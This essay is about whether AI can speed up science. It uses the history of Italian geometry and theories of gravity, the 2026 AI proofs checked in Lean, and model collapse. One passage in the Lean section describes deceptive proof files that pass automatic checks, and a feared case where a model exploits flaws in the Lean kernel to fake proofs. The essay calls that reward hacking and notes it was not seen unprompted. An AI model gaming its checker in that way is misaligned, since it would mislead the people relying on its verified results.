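Mathematics as a whole has relied on judgement since the Greeks without collapsing. This is weaker evidence of reliability than it looks, because nobody has measured the error rate in a representative sample of old papers. In the exchange that prompted Mumford's email, one participant claimed that the known errors were all bad proofs of true theorems. Another replied that people forget false proofs of false statements.

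Carl Friedrich Gauss's 1799 proof that every polynomial equation has a solution relied on an unproved fact about curves that he said nobody had ever doubted. According to Hirsch, no one filled that gap until 1920. The gap did no harm because the fact was true. Severi's false claims did more damage in a few decades, because they were wrong and readers couldn't easily separate them from sound results.

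Judging by the one case that historians know well, a school with strong shared intuitions seems able to do excellent work for about half a century before it is in serious danger. The time probably matters less than how often its members face checks they can't dispute and whether outsiders can follow their reasoning. Repair took another two decades or so and required mathematicians who wrote arguments in smaller steps, reached the same results by different methods, and tested old claims in new settings.

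AI systems could go through half a century's worth of argument much faster than people, so a drift like Severi's might also happen faster. If copies of one model both write and judge the proofs, they are more like a single school than like mathematics as a whole.

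## Theories of gravity: how much observation progress needed

Mathematicians could correct the Italian school's mistakes with more mathematics, but a theory of gravity can be free of mathematical mistakes and still be wrong about the world. Physicists had to look at the sky to find out, so the study of gravity was never a closed loop. The amount of observation they needed varied enormously from one step to the next.

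### Kepler and eight arcminutes

The Danish astronomer Tycho Brahe spent decades measuring the positions of the planets with the naked eye. His measurements were accurate to about 2 arcminutes, a fifteenth of the width of the full Moon. Johannes Kepler started work on Tycho's data for Mars in 1600. One of his early models, described in *Quasi periodic motions from Hipparchus to Kolmogorov*, predicted the planet's direction very accurately but put it at the wrong distance from the Sun. Kepler knew the model was false but kept using it to calculate directions quickly.

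Another model missed Mars's observed position by 8 arcminutes. *Demonstrating the Elliptical Orbit of Mars using Naked Eye Data* (2016) identifies it as an egg-shaped orbit, whereas *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* (2020) identifies it as a model with an *equant*, a point from which the planet would seem to move at a steady rate. Kepler trusted the accuracy of Tycho's observations, so he rejected the model, and in 1609 he published his conclusion that Mars moves in an ellipse with the Sun at one focus.

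The ellipse is very close to a circle. Kepler put its eccentricity, a measure of how stretched it is, at about 0.0926, which makes it only 0.4% narrower than it is long. Kepler himself noted that the ancient astronomer Ptolemy had claimed an accuracy of no better than 10 arcminutes. With data that coarse, Kepler would have had no reason to try to explain an error of 8 arcminutes, however well he reasoned.

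The next step relied more on reasoning. According to *Lambert's problem in orbital dynamics* (2025), Kepler barely checked the other planets before concluding that they also moved in ellipses, because he thought the harmony of nature required it. Later observations confirmed that they do.

### Newton, Neptune and Vulcan

Isaac Newton had Kepler's laws, measurements of falling bodies, and the distance to the Moon. One of Kepler's laws is that *T*² is proportional to *r*³, where *T* is the time a planet takes to orbit the Sun and *r* is its distance from the Sun. A body moving in a circle accelerates towards the centre at 4π²*r*/*T*², so the planets' acceleration must be proportional to *r*/*r*³, or 1/*r*².

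Newton added the idea that the same force makes things fall on Earth. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as we are, so it should accelerate 60², or 3,600, times more slowly than a falling stone. That gives 9.8/3,600, or 0.0027 metres per second per second, and the Moon's orbit gives the same figure. When Newton first tried this in the 1660s, the match was only rough, because his figure for the size of the Earth was too small. By the time he published the theory in 1687, a French survey had supplied a better one.

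Later measurements supported Newton's theory. Some French surveys had suggested that the Earth was longer from pole to pole, but expeditions in the 1730s found that it bulges at the equator, as the theory required. The theory's most impressive success was the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Uranus was straying from its predicted path, and the French astronomer Urbain Le Verrier calculated where an unseen planet would have to be to cause this. Observers in Berlin found Neptune within one degree of that position on the first night they looked.

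Le Verrier then applied the same reasoning to Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun, its *perihelion*, slowly moves around the Sun. The pull of the other planets explains about 530 arcseconds of this movement per century. In 1859 Le Verrier found another 38 that this pull did not explain, which Simon Newcomb later revised to 43. At 43 arcseconds per century, the perihelion would take 3 million years to go around the Sun once.

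Le Verrier proposed another unseen planet, or a group of small bodies, inside Mercury's orbit. A village doctor reported seeing a dark spot cross the Sun, and Le Verrier questioned him, believed him, and named the planet Vulcan. Astronomers searched for it at eclipses for about 50 years. Le Verrier still believed it existed when he died in 1877. Two astronomers reported seeing it in 1878, but the positions they gave disagreed and nobody could confirm either.

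Le Verrier's arithmetic was right for both Uranus and Mercury. Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit because of an unknown planet, and Mercury did because Newton's law was slightly wrong. He could not have distinguished the two cases by reasoning alone.

### Einstein's wrong theory and his right one

Albert Einstein's main clue was that all objects fall at the same rate, which experiments had confirmed very precisely. If so, a person in a closed room can't tell whether gravity is pulling them down or a rocket is pushing the room up. Einstein wanted a theory that included this principle and agreed with his earlier work on the speed of light. In 1913 he and the mathematician Marcel Grossmann published a draft, known as the *Entwurf* theory.

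Einstein had Mercury in mind from early on. *Einstein and the Perihelion Motion of Mercury* (Janssen and Renn, 2021) describes how he and his friend Michele Besso used the draft theory to calculate the perihelion's motion in 1913. They got only 18 of the missing 43 arcseconds, but Einstein kept the theory for about two years. In November 1915 he replaced it with general relativity and got all 43. *Einstein and the problem of confirmation by previously known evidence* (2022) calls the methods used in the two calculations virtually identical.

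In general relativity, the perihelion advances in each orbit by

6π*GM* / (*c*²*a*(1 − *e*²)) radians

where *G* is the gravitational constant, *M* is the Sun's mass, *c* is the speed of light, *a* is Mercury's average distance from the Sun (strictly, half the length of its orbit) and *e* is the eccentricity. This comes to about 0.0000005 radians per orbit. Mercury completes 415 orbits in a century, which gives 43 arcseconds. Astronomers already knew every quantity in the formula, so Einstein had nothing to adjust to make it fit. That is why the match was strong evidence even though the anomaly was over 50 years old.

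### A century of tests

General relativity also predicted that starlight passing the edge of the Sun would bend by 1.75 arcseconds. The draft theory had predicted half as much. A German expedition went to Crimea to measure the bending at the eclipse of August 1914, but war broke out and the Russians detained the astronomers. A successful measurement would probably have refuted the draft theory, which Einstein still held at the time.

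British astronomers measured the bending during the 1919 eclipse. Their two preferred sets of photographs gave 1.98 and 1.61 arcseconds. A third set gave 0.93, close to the smaller prediction, but they set it aside because the images were blurred. In 1979 a remeasurement of the blurred plates with modern equipment gave about 1.55, so the astronomers seem to have been right to set aside the original figure.

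Einstein predicted gravitational waves, ripples in space and time, in 1916. Twenty years later he and Nathan Rosen wrote a paper arguing that they didn't exist, and a referee found a mistake in it. Radio astronomers later found two stars circling each other in a shrinking orbit, as they would if they were losing energy to such waves. The LIGO detectors first measured a wave directly in 2015. It changed the length of each detector's 4-kilometre arms by about a four-hundredth of the width of a proton.

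In 2017, gravitational waves from two colliding neutron stars arrived within two seconds of a burst of gamma rays, after travelling for 130 million years. Gravity and light must therefore travel at almost exactly the same speed. This ruled out a family of rival theories that had fitted all earlier observations.

Over these four centuries, the external inputs were observations of the sky and the Earth, along with mathematics developed for other purposes. Researchers selected theories for mathematical consistency and agreement with observation. Neither test was a verifier, because Newton's theory passed both for 170 years and was still slightly wrong. Population diversity was fairly high, with researchers in several countries pursuing competing theories. Results accumulated in published data and equations, and each new theory had to reproduce the successes of the old one.

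### Could a better reasoner have managed with less?

Yudkowsky has long argued that people use evidence very inefficiently. In *Einstein's Speed*, he points out that Einstein had almost no new data on gravity. Einstein worked out what the other laws of physics had in common and asked what law of gravity would fit. Yudkowsky imagines another Earth where nobody does this. Physicists there keep correcting Newton's law as new measurements come in, find Einstein's equations only at the end, and conclude that nobody could have found them with less data.

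*That Alien Message* takes the argument much further with a story in which flickering stars send a message at one bit per second. The people of Earth, who are much cleverer on average than we are, receive about 4 million bits in six weeks and then have ten years to think before more arrive. They gradually work out the physics of the universe the message came from. Yudkowsky concludes that a superintelligence watching a falling apple through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading theory.

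A computational physicist who writes as titotal objects that the video doesn't contain the necessary information. Two apples half a metre apart attract each other with a force of about 3 trillionths of a newton, and a gentle breeze pushes on them billions of times harder. Henry Cavendish needed a 160 kg ball and a specially built balance to measure such a force. The apples' fall could also have many other explanations, such as that the camera is on an accelerating spaceship or that the ground simply attracts things. Explaining the fall by mass requires an unseen object 25 orders of magnitude heavier than anything in the picture.

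titotal takes Yudkowsky to mean that the superintelligence would think general relativity fairly likely, which is more than he wrote. Merely having the theory on a list is a weaker achievement, and a mind that knew enough mathematics might manage it. But the list would be very long, and the theory would be of little use until something moved it near the top.

Different theories can easily fit one anomaly, such as the unexplained 43 arcseconds per century in the precession of Mercury's orbit. In 1894 the American astronomer Asaph Hall pointed out that gravity would produce this precession if it weakened with distance to the power 2.00000016 instead of 2. In 1913 the Finnish physicist Gunnar Nordström proposed a different theory that was simpler than Einstein's, agreed with special relativity, and predicted that all objects fall at the same rate.

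| Explanation | Arcseconds per century it gives for Mercury | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Vulcan | 43, with a suitable mass and orbit | Searches at eclipses found no planet |
| Hall's changed power | 43, by choice of the power | The Moon's orbit would turn by about 140 extra arcseconds a century |
| Nordström's theory | −7 (the wrong direction) | Mercury, and the bending of starlight |
| Einstein's 1913 draft | 18 | Mercury, and the bending of starlight |
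| General relativity | 43, with nothing to adjust | None so far |

Yudkowsky could fairly reply that a good reasoner would never have taken Hall's odd exponent seriously, but Nordström's theory was elegant, and Einstein treated it as a serious competitor.

Searching through theories also takes a lot of computation. Yudkowsky says each bit of evidence can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, weighted by how likely they are, so 100 bits could in principle pick out one theory from 2<sup>100</sup> equally likely ones. But a computer that tested a billion billion theories a second would need about 40,000 years to test them all, and each further bit would double the time. Yudkowsky acknowledges that the theoretical limit he cites assumes infinite computing power. A real reasoner has to skip almost every candidate, as Einstein did by considering only theories with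 certain properties, and may skip the right one.

Yudkowsky's *Einstein's Arrogance* also defends Einstein's confidence in general relativity. Asked what he would have done if the 1919 eclipse observations had contradicted the theory, Einstein said he would have felt sorry for God, because the theory was correct. Picking one possibility out of a million takes about 20 bits of evidence, so Yudkowsky argues that Einstein must have had a great deal of evidence before the right equations occurred to him. It would be a strange coincidence if he had just enough evidence to think of them but not enough to be confident in them. Yudkowsky advises critics to wait until someone this confident is wrong.

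In March 1914 Einstein wrote to Besso that he no longer doubted his draft theory of gravity, whether or not the coming eclipse observations succeeded. The draft was wrong, but he was as sure of it as he later was of the correct theory. This episode also contradicts Yudkowsky's claim that Einstein made no mistakes that needed experimental evidence to correct. The draft's figure of 18 arcseconds for Mercury was a warning, and Einstein later listed it among his three reasons for giving up the draft. The other two reasons were mathematical, though, and he needed no new measurements to find the correct theory. Yudkowsky's main point about Einstein therefore holds, although he oversimplifies the history.

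Yudkowsky also cautions that people remember whoever reached the answer first, and that will often be someone who guessed correctly from little evidence. The failures are missing from the record, as with Leray's work in the prison camp. He recommends relying on such reasoning only when experiments are very expensive or dangerous.

titotal agrees that an AI could have found the laws of physics far faster than people did if it had the same experimental results. The two sides still disagree about how often the results needed for the next discovery already exist.

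### Pope and Byrnes on data and judgement

Quintin Pope and Steven Byrnes disagree on the same question. Pope's 2023 essay, *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, argues against expecting AI to repeat the leap that humans made once they had culture. He roughly estimates that a brain makes 1.2 billion learning updates in a 20-year generation. Before culture, almost all of that learning was lost when the person died. If people could pass on even one part in 10,000, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than evolution. Pope thinks AI training has no comparable waste left to remove. He believes humans became so versatile by building up an ever broader body of knowledge to learn from, so he sees no reason to expect AI to suddenly become more general without new data to match.

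In *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, Byrnes argues that research needs experiments but that judgement drives and directs it, because researchers need good theory to choose and interpret their measurements. Evolution makes progress without judgement, but only where an extraordinary amount of trial and error is possible. He also partly accepts the complaint that fields with little clear evidence, such as moral philosophy and economics, have made little progress.

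Byrnes reads Pope as treating data as the only bottleneck, but Pope did not go that far. Pope also listed AI systems doing AI research as a way a fast takeoff could happen.

Each of them is right about part of the history of gravity. Kepler could not have found the ellipse without Tycho's measurements. From 1859 to 1915, physicists had published figures for Mercury's orbit but lacked the right theory. After 1916 they had the theory but waited 99 years for a detector sensitive enough to pick up gravitational waves. An AI with excellent judgement might have greatly shortened the wait for the theory. It could have shortened the wait for the detector only by helping to design and build it sooner.

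A recent experiment with AI supports the same conclusion. In *Asking the right question is key to AI discovery* (2026), language models chose measurements in a simulated system with three variables and tried to work out its law. The law had a narrow feature that was easy to miss, because smooth curves fitted the early data equally well and the models had no reason to look in the gap between measurements. The model Sonnet 5.5 recovered the true law in all 10 trials where it measured at least three points across the feature. The difficulty was in deciding to look there. Better judgement would have helped, but so would spreading the early measurements more widely.

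### When evidence arrives slowly

Astronomers could keep reusing Tycho's tables, but drug researchers usually need new evidence for each new drug. A trial to measure whether patients live five years longer has to run for at least five years after researchers recruit the patients. AI can't shorten those five years, but *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) suggests that it could speed up recruitment by searching health records for suitable people.

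Blekhman, in *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, applies a rule from computer engineering called Amdahl's law. If AI makes a fraction *f* of a project *s* times faster, the whole project becomes

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

times faster. Suppose reading the literature and thinking of hypotheses take 5% of a project's time. Making them 100 times faster speeds up the whole project by a factor of only 1.05. Even if they took half the time, the factor would be just under 2.

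This calculation assumes that researchers run the same experiments as before. If better judgement doubled the share of drugs that succeed in trials, companies would get twice as many useful drugs from the same number of patients, although each drug would still take as long to test. Byrnes's argument therefore applies to medicine too, but more to how much researchers get from each round of testing than to how long the round takes.

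Scientists already report some of this pressure. In *AI in Science*, Codreanu, Imas and colleagues (2026) surveyed 637 researchers in the US and UK, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about a quarter said it had shrunk. About 44% said their main bottleneck had moved to a later stage of research over the past two years. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that 46% of those who saved time spent more than a quarter of that time checking the AI's work.

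The survey is limited because Google employees led it, the answers are scientists' own impressions, and, as Hall notes, recruiting through online panels may have attracted frequent AI users. A longer backlog could also mean that AI produces many ideas that aren't worth testing. Codreanu told Gamble (2026), in *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, that the study had not measured the quality of the hypotheses, though he suspected that many deserved a test. About half of the scientists also said that AI pushed them towards safer projects, which are less likely to reveal an anomaly like Mercury's unexplained 43 arcseconds.

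Laboratories can automate some of the testing. The Stanford data scientist James Zou told Hall that existing automated laboratories mostly handle some kinds of chemistry, and that experiments on animals are much harder to automate. Codreanu expects faster progress in computational fields, where researchers can propose and test an idea entirely on a computer. Even there, he says, they need computing power, good data, and reliable ways to measure success.

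## AI mathematics with proof-checking software

Mathematics has the most reliable measure of success of any field that researchers can pursue entirely on a computer. Software called a proof checker can check whether an argument is valid far more strictly than any human referee. Mathematicians worked without one for more than two thousand years and risked episodes like the collapse of Italian geometry. In 2026, AI systems settled several of the most famous open problems in mathematics, and a proof checker confirmed most of the results.

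### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language for writing definitions, statements and proofs precisely enough for a computer to check. Sonny, in *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not*, gives about the smallest possible example:

`theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl`

The statement comes between the colon and `:=`, and the proof comes after. The proof here is `rfl`, short for reflexivity, which means both sides calculate to the same value. Lean's *kernel*, a small program that has to approve every proof, works out 2 + 2 from the definition of addition, gets 4, and accepts the proof. If you change the 4 to a 5, the kernel rejects it.

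Proving that 0 + *n* = *n* for every natural number *n* takes more than calculation. Lean defines addition by two rules, *n* + 0 = *n* and *n* + (*m* + 1) = (*n* + *m*) + 1, and neither gives the result directly. The command `induction n` replaces the goal with two smaller ones. The first is 0 + 0 = 0, which follows from the first rule. The second is 0 + (*n* + 1) = *n* + 1, assuming that 0 + *n* = *n*. The second rule turns the left side into (0 + *n*) + 1, and the assumption turns that into *n* + 1, which completes the proof.

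Lean users call commands like this *tactics*. Proving a theorem with tactics resembles a one-player game. The remaining goals are the position, each tactic is a move, and the player wins when no goals remain. As in chess, fixed rules determine whether a win counts.

Unlike a chess game, a search for a proof can go on forever. If it finds no proof, the statement might be false, or it might be true but hard to prove. A chess program can also play against itself, so its opponent is always at the right level. A program that proves theorems has no opponent, so it needs a supply of problems that are hard enough to teach it something but easy enough that it can solve some of them.

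Lean also lets mathematicians build safely on earlier results. In *Lean for the working mathematician*, Taylor (2026) gives the size of Lean's library, Mathlib, as his main reason for using Lean. Mathematicians can use any theorem in Mathlib in a new proof without proving it again. Jaffe and Quinn worried that one false result could ruin everything built on it, but this risk nearly disappears when a checker has approved every step.

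### AlphaProof

Google DeepMind's AlphaProof adapted AlphaZero's method to Lean. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how it learned in three stages.

The first stage was to get enough problems. People had written few problems in Lean but a great many in ordinary language. Hubert and colleagues used a version of Google's Gemini model to translate about a million of these into about 80 million formal statements. In tests, the model's first translation of a problem was right about 60% of the time. Even a mistranslation is a definite mathematical statement, so AlphaProof could learn from trying to prove or disprove it.

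The second stage used AlphaZero's loop of search and training, with tactics in place of moves and Lean in place of the rules of the game. The network trained on the tactics that had led to complete proofs. As it improved, it could solve problems that had been too hard. A large collection of problems of varied difficulty therefore partly served the purpose of an equally matched opponent in self-play, which is to keep the challenge close to the network's current ability.

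The third stage was for problems that were still too hard. If the search never finds a proof, the network has no success to learn from. AlphaProof therefore generated many variants of the hard problem and trained on those before returning to the original. For example, the first problem of the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad was to find every real number α for which

⌊α⌋ + ⌊2α⌋ + … + ⌊*n*α⌋

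is a multiple of *n* for every positive whole number *n*, where ⌊*x*⌋ means *x* rounded down. An easier variant would allow only whole numbers α. Rounding then changes nothing, and the sum is α*n*(*n* + 1)/2. This is a multiple of *n* exactly when α(*n* + 1)/2 is a whole number. Taking *n* = 2 shows that α must be even, and every even α works. The even numbers are also the answer to the full problem, so a program that had solved the variant would know what to aim for.

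AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at that Olympiad, including the hardest, and DeepMind's geometry program solved a fourth. Google DeepMind (2024) reported a score of 28 out of 42, which would have earned a silver medal, one point short of gold. The programs took up to three days on some problems, while contestants had two sessions of four and a half hours. People translated the problems into Lean by hand, because a proof of a mistranslated problem would not have solved the original.

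### From contest problems to open ones

Less than two years later, AI systems were solving problems that no person had solved. The Brief's *AI finally solves some math problems mathematicians couldn't* (2026) describes an agent from May 2026 that used a language model to suggest proof strategies and Lean to check each step. The agent solved nine open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős.

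That month an internal OpenAI model also disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures, a 1946 claim about how many pairs among *n* points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, so selection here relied on expert judges.

The counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which people found in July with Anthropic's model Fable, was much easier to check. The conjecture was about when a map built from polynomials can be reversed by another such map. A counterexample is a specific list of polynomials, so anyone can test it by calculation. The mathematician Terence Tao noted that checking it is extremely quick but that brute force would have been very unlikely to find it.

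In September, OpenAI's model proved that the Navier–Stokes equations for the motion of fluids can "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed. Scientific American reported that Lean had certified the proof and that people disputed where the approach came from. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI took up the problem after learning of a method that he and his colleague Levent Alpöge were using on a related one. OpenAI denied this. If Buckmaster is right, the model had outside input that might not appear in a list of its prompts.

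OpenAI then released hundreds of results at once in October. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites a count of 377, most of them from a single prompt. One was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which implies that for many optimization problems, even slightly improving on the standard approximate methods is as hard as solving some of the hardest problems in computing. The proof came with a Lean version. Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof used a completely new construction.

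Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, reports that the same release contains 722 papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. OpenAI has retracted three of the roughly 400 papers without such code because of a sign error. These retractions are under 1% of that group, but they reflect only mistakes people found in the first month.

### The Riemann hypothesis

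The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and implies a very precise estimate of how many primes there are up to any given size. It concerns the zeta function, which turns one complex number (a number with a real part and an imaginary part) into another. The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on. The hypothesis is that wherever else the function equals zero, the real part of the input is exactly 1/2.

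People wrote the formal statement of the Riemann hypothesis before anyone had a proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025), in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, describe how they built up the theory of the zeta function in Mathlib and stated the hypothesis there. In words, if the zeta function is zero at a complex number *s*, and *s* is neither 1 nor a negative even integer, then the real part of *s* is 1/2. The zeta function has no value at 1, but Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere, so Mathlib assigns one. Excluding 1 keeps that assigned value from affecting the statement.

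In August 2026, an Anthropic employee asked an unreleased version of the company's model Claude to attempt the hypothesis. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) reports that Claude failed but improved a long-standing lower bound on the fraction of zeros that satisfy the hypothesis. On 20 November, Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a full proof that he had found with Claude.

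*Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Alpöge's account of who did what. Alpöge was trying to combine two quite different ideas that had worked together in a simplified setting, and he found the corresponding setting for the real problem. He writes that Claude far outpaced him from there.

He gives one example out of what he says were tens. Mathematicians proved long ago a version of the hypothesis in which polynomials replace whole numbers. One proof, by Stepanov, depends on *multiplicity*, the number of times a function vanishes at the same point. Multiplicity is easy to find by differentiating a polynomial, but nobody can differentiate a whole number in the same way. Alpöge and Claude looked for a substitute in chains of *theta lifts*, which turn one highly symmetric function into another. Claude suggested that, for numbers up to size *X*, the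 chain should have √*X* links. For numbers up to a million, that means a thousand lifts, which Alpöge expected to astonish other mathematicians.

The work also had other inputs. Alpöge's timeline begins with an OpenAI announcement on 6 October about a determinant related to Stepanov's method, and it ends 41 days later. Torres cites the number theorist Filippo Nuccio as saying the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

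Alpöge published the proof only as about 17 million lines of Lean code, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, thinks 17 million lines is probably more Lean code than people have ever written. Nobody could have read the code before deciding whether to believe the proof.

Eight days earlier, Buzzard had listed four questions to ask about any such code. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered all four within a day:

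- **Is the formal statement right?** Experts had already vetted Mathlib's version of the hypothesis.
- **Does the code compile?** Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof.
- **Does it prove that statement?** Two independent tools compared the theorem in Alpöge's code with Mathlib's statement and found that they matched.
- **Is the proof valid?** Several checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted it. They worked from an exported file so that any malicious code in the original could not interfere.

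*Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) reports that one checker went through the whole proof in under 28 minutes on a large computer, and another took just over 3 minutes. By comparison, more than a year passed between Wiles's announcement that he had proved Fermat's Last Theorem and the repair of a gap in the proof.

Mowshowitz also quotes Yudkowsky, who thinks the methods should work for anything that "you can definitely test", including making AI better at making AI. But much of AI research has no test as definite as Lean's. The proof is strong evidence that a capable model can make a great deal of progress when it has a verifier. It is weaker evidence about research without human direction, because Alpöge chose the approach and guided the work for months.

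### A four-dimensional sphere

On 4 December, OpenAI published six papers, written by an internal model, that disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture held that any space that can be continuously stretched and bent into the four-dimensional sphere can also be turned into it smoothly, without any creases. The model constructed "exotic" spheres, which can be turned into the standard sphere continuously but not smoothly.

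The papers contain two arguments. One uses *monopoles*, solutions to equations borrowed from physics, and has a Lean proof. The other uses *lasagna modules*, which Kim Morrison, Kevin Walker and Paul Wedrich invented to tell four-dimensional spaces apart. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026) was excited to see the model follow a programme Morrison had helped develop. But Morrison added, half joking, that without a Lean proof the lasagna argument might be nonsense, and set up a public project for people and their AI systems to write that proof.

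In this case, people supplied the problem and much of the theory behind the lasagna argument, and the model supplied the exotic spheres and both arguments. Lean confirmed that the conjecture is false. GeekRadar's *OpenAI's four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) notes that the papers claim more than the checked theorem, which needs only one exotic sphere. For example, they claim that there are infinitely many.

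### Schaul's sealed system and the real ones

Two years before Alpöge's proof, Schaul imagined a closed system that searches for a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Its agent earns one point for each new verified proof of a statement in the collection it was given. It can also formulate *lemmas*, smaller results that help to prove larger ones, and add them to a list that starts out empty. In his scenario, the agent learns to break theorems into parts and find reusable lemmas, and eventually proves the Riemann hypothesis.

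| | Schaul's imagined system | AlphaProof | The Riemann proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| External input | Lean, theorems and conjectures, all at the start | Lean, Mathlib, about a million problems written by people | Lean, Mathlib, decades of number theory, Alpöge's guidance |
| Selection | Lean | Lean | Alpöge's and Claude's judgement during the search, then Lean |
| Population diversity | One agent | One network, with varied problems | One mathematician and one model, using many people's ideas |
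| Accumulation | A growing list of lemmas | The network's parameters | 175,187 files of Lean code, built on Mathlib |

AlphaProof's training was close to Schaul's design because, once the system had a set of problems, it learned from its own verified proofs. But it stored what it learned in its network and did not build a theory from its own lemmas.

The Riemann proof achieved the result Schaul imagined, but through a much more open process. Claude had learned from human writing, so it started with an enormous amount of theory that Schaul's agent might have had to develop itself. Claude also had help choosing where to look from Alpöge, an expert who could recognize a promising line of work long before it led to a proof. Schaul's agent would have to learn which lines were worth pursuing from delayed results, because it gets no points for a lemma until the lemma helps prove something in the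 collection.

It is unclear how much of that help was necessary. OpenAI's October results suggest that a single prompt is now enough for many open problems. Claude's failed attempt in August suggests that the Riemann hypothesis needed more, though the model may also have improved by November. The most informative comparison would be to run the same model on the hypothesis with and without Alpöge's guidance, but nobody has reported doing this. It would be easy to give a sealed system all of Mathlib and the mathematical literature at the start, but harder to replace the person who notices which two ideas to combine.

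### What the checker leaves open

Lean checks that a proof establishes the formal statement, but not whether that statement means what its author intended. Buzzard's post gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. In this version, *a*<sup>*n*</sup> + *b*<sup>*n*</sup> never equals *c*<sup>*n*</sup> for natural numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* with *n* at least 3. But 0 is a natural number in Lean, so 0³ + 0³ = 0³ is a counterexample.

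People would soon notice that mistake, because nobody could prove the false statement. A mistake that makes a theorem too easy is more dangerous. If a statement accidentally assumes something impossible, for instance, Lean will accept a valid proof of it that has no mathematical content. Sonny built seven tiny Lean files, five of which seem to prove that 2 + 2 = 5 and one of which treats 1 as a prime number. Three of the deceptive files passed every automatic check by misusing definitions, so the only way to catch them was to read the definitions.

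Reading the definitions is manageable for the Riemann hypothesis, whose statement takes a couple of lines and uses well-tested parts of Mathlib. It is much harder for the classification of finite simple groups, a theorem that lists the basic building blocks of symmetry. The company Axiom announced a Lean proof of it in 2026. Just stating the theorem takes about 5,600 lines of essential definitions in an AI-written library, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked them carefully. He thought the best evidence that the definitions were right was that Axiom's system had proved the theorem. This is reasonable evidence, since most mistakes in such a list would make the theorem false, but it is still an inference that the proof checker can't guarantee.

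The code sometimes proves less than the paper it accompanies. Buzzard found that in about 38 of 290 cases from OpenAI's October release, the Lean code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that it did. One paper gives a proof of Lech's conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but its Lean code proves only a corollary.

The checker can also have bugs. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, reports that in 2026 AI models became very good at finding flaws in Lean's kernel. Some people feared that a model under pressure to produce a proof might exploit a flaw instead, which would be a form of reward hacking. Breitner had not seen any model try this without being asked to. As a precaution, he supervised Claude in writing a new checker, con-leche, and a proof that the checker never accepts a contradiction. de Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified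 Kernels*, notes that this proof assumes ordinary set theory is consistent, and that the compiler could also have bugs. AI is therefore helping to build the verifier that checks its work. This matters less for the Riemann proof, because older checkers also accepted it.

Lean also doesn't check whether a theorem is worth proving. It would accept a valid proof of 2 + 2 = 4 just as it would accept one of the Riemann hypothesis, so a system that earned a point for every new theorem could produce trivial ones forever. Lean doesn't check whether definitions are well chosen either, and a clumsy definition can be consistent and still make everything built on it harder to use. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026) supports putting mathematics into Lean on a large scale but warns that doing it badly would probably cause lasting damage. Lean would have rejected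 Enriques's flawed proof of 1936, but it would not have supplied the theory of schemes that finally made his idea precise.

AI systems have invented new constructions for given problems, such as the one that impressed Moshkovitz. But people posed all five of the best-known problems that AI settled in 2026, the most recent in 2002. These results are therefore weak evidence about whether a closed loop could keep finding good problems after it ran out of the ones people had posed.

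## Language models trained on their own output

In a loop that didn't depend on people for its problems, a model would produce its own training material. The simplest way is to train each new language model on text written by the previous one. If the text isn't filtered, the models get worse.

### Model collapse

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) call this decline *model collapse* in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. Each generation of models learns from text written by the previous one, so errors build up. Rare kinds of output disappear first. Later models produce a narrow range of output that has little in common with the original data.

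A bell curve with a variance (a measure of spread) of 1 can stand in for the language model. The mean and variance of 100 random samples from this curve define a second curve, 100 samples from the second curve define a third, and so on. Samples lie slightly closer on average to their own mean than to the centre of the curve they came from, so the plain formula for variance, which divides by the number of samples *n*, gives a result that is slightly too low on average. Each generation multiplies the expected variance by (*n* − 1)/*n*, or 0.99. After 100 generations, it is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, of its original value.

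Statisticians often correct for this by dividing by *n* − 1 instead. The average variance over many runs then stays at 1, but in a typical run the variance still shrinks by about 1% a generation. This happens because each generation multiplies the variance by a random factor, and a rise of 10% followed by a fall of 10% leaves 99% of the original. A few runs with very large variances keep the average up. Shumailov and colleagues proved that the variance goes to zero with probability 1 even with the corrected formula. *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) gives bounds on how quickly it does so.

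Rare events disappear in a similar way. Something that happens 1% of the time has a 37% chance of being absent from 100 samples. If the next model copies the frequencies in those samples, it gives the event a probability of zero, and the event never comes back.

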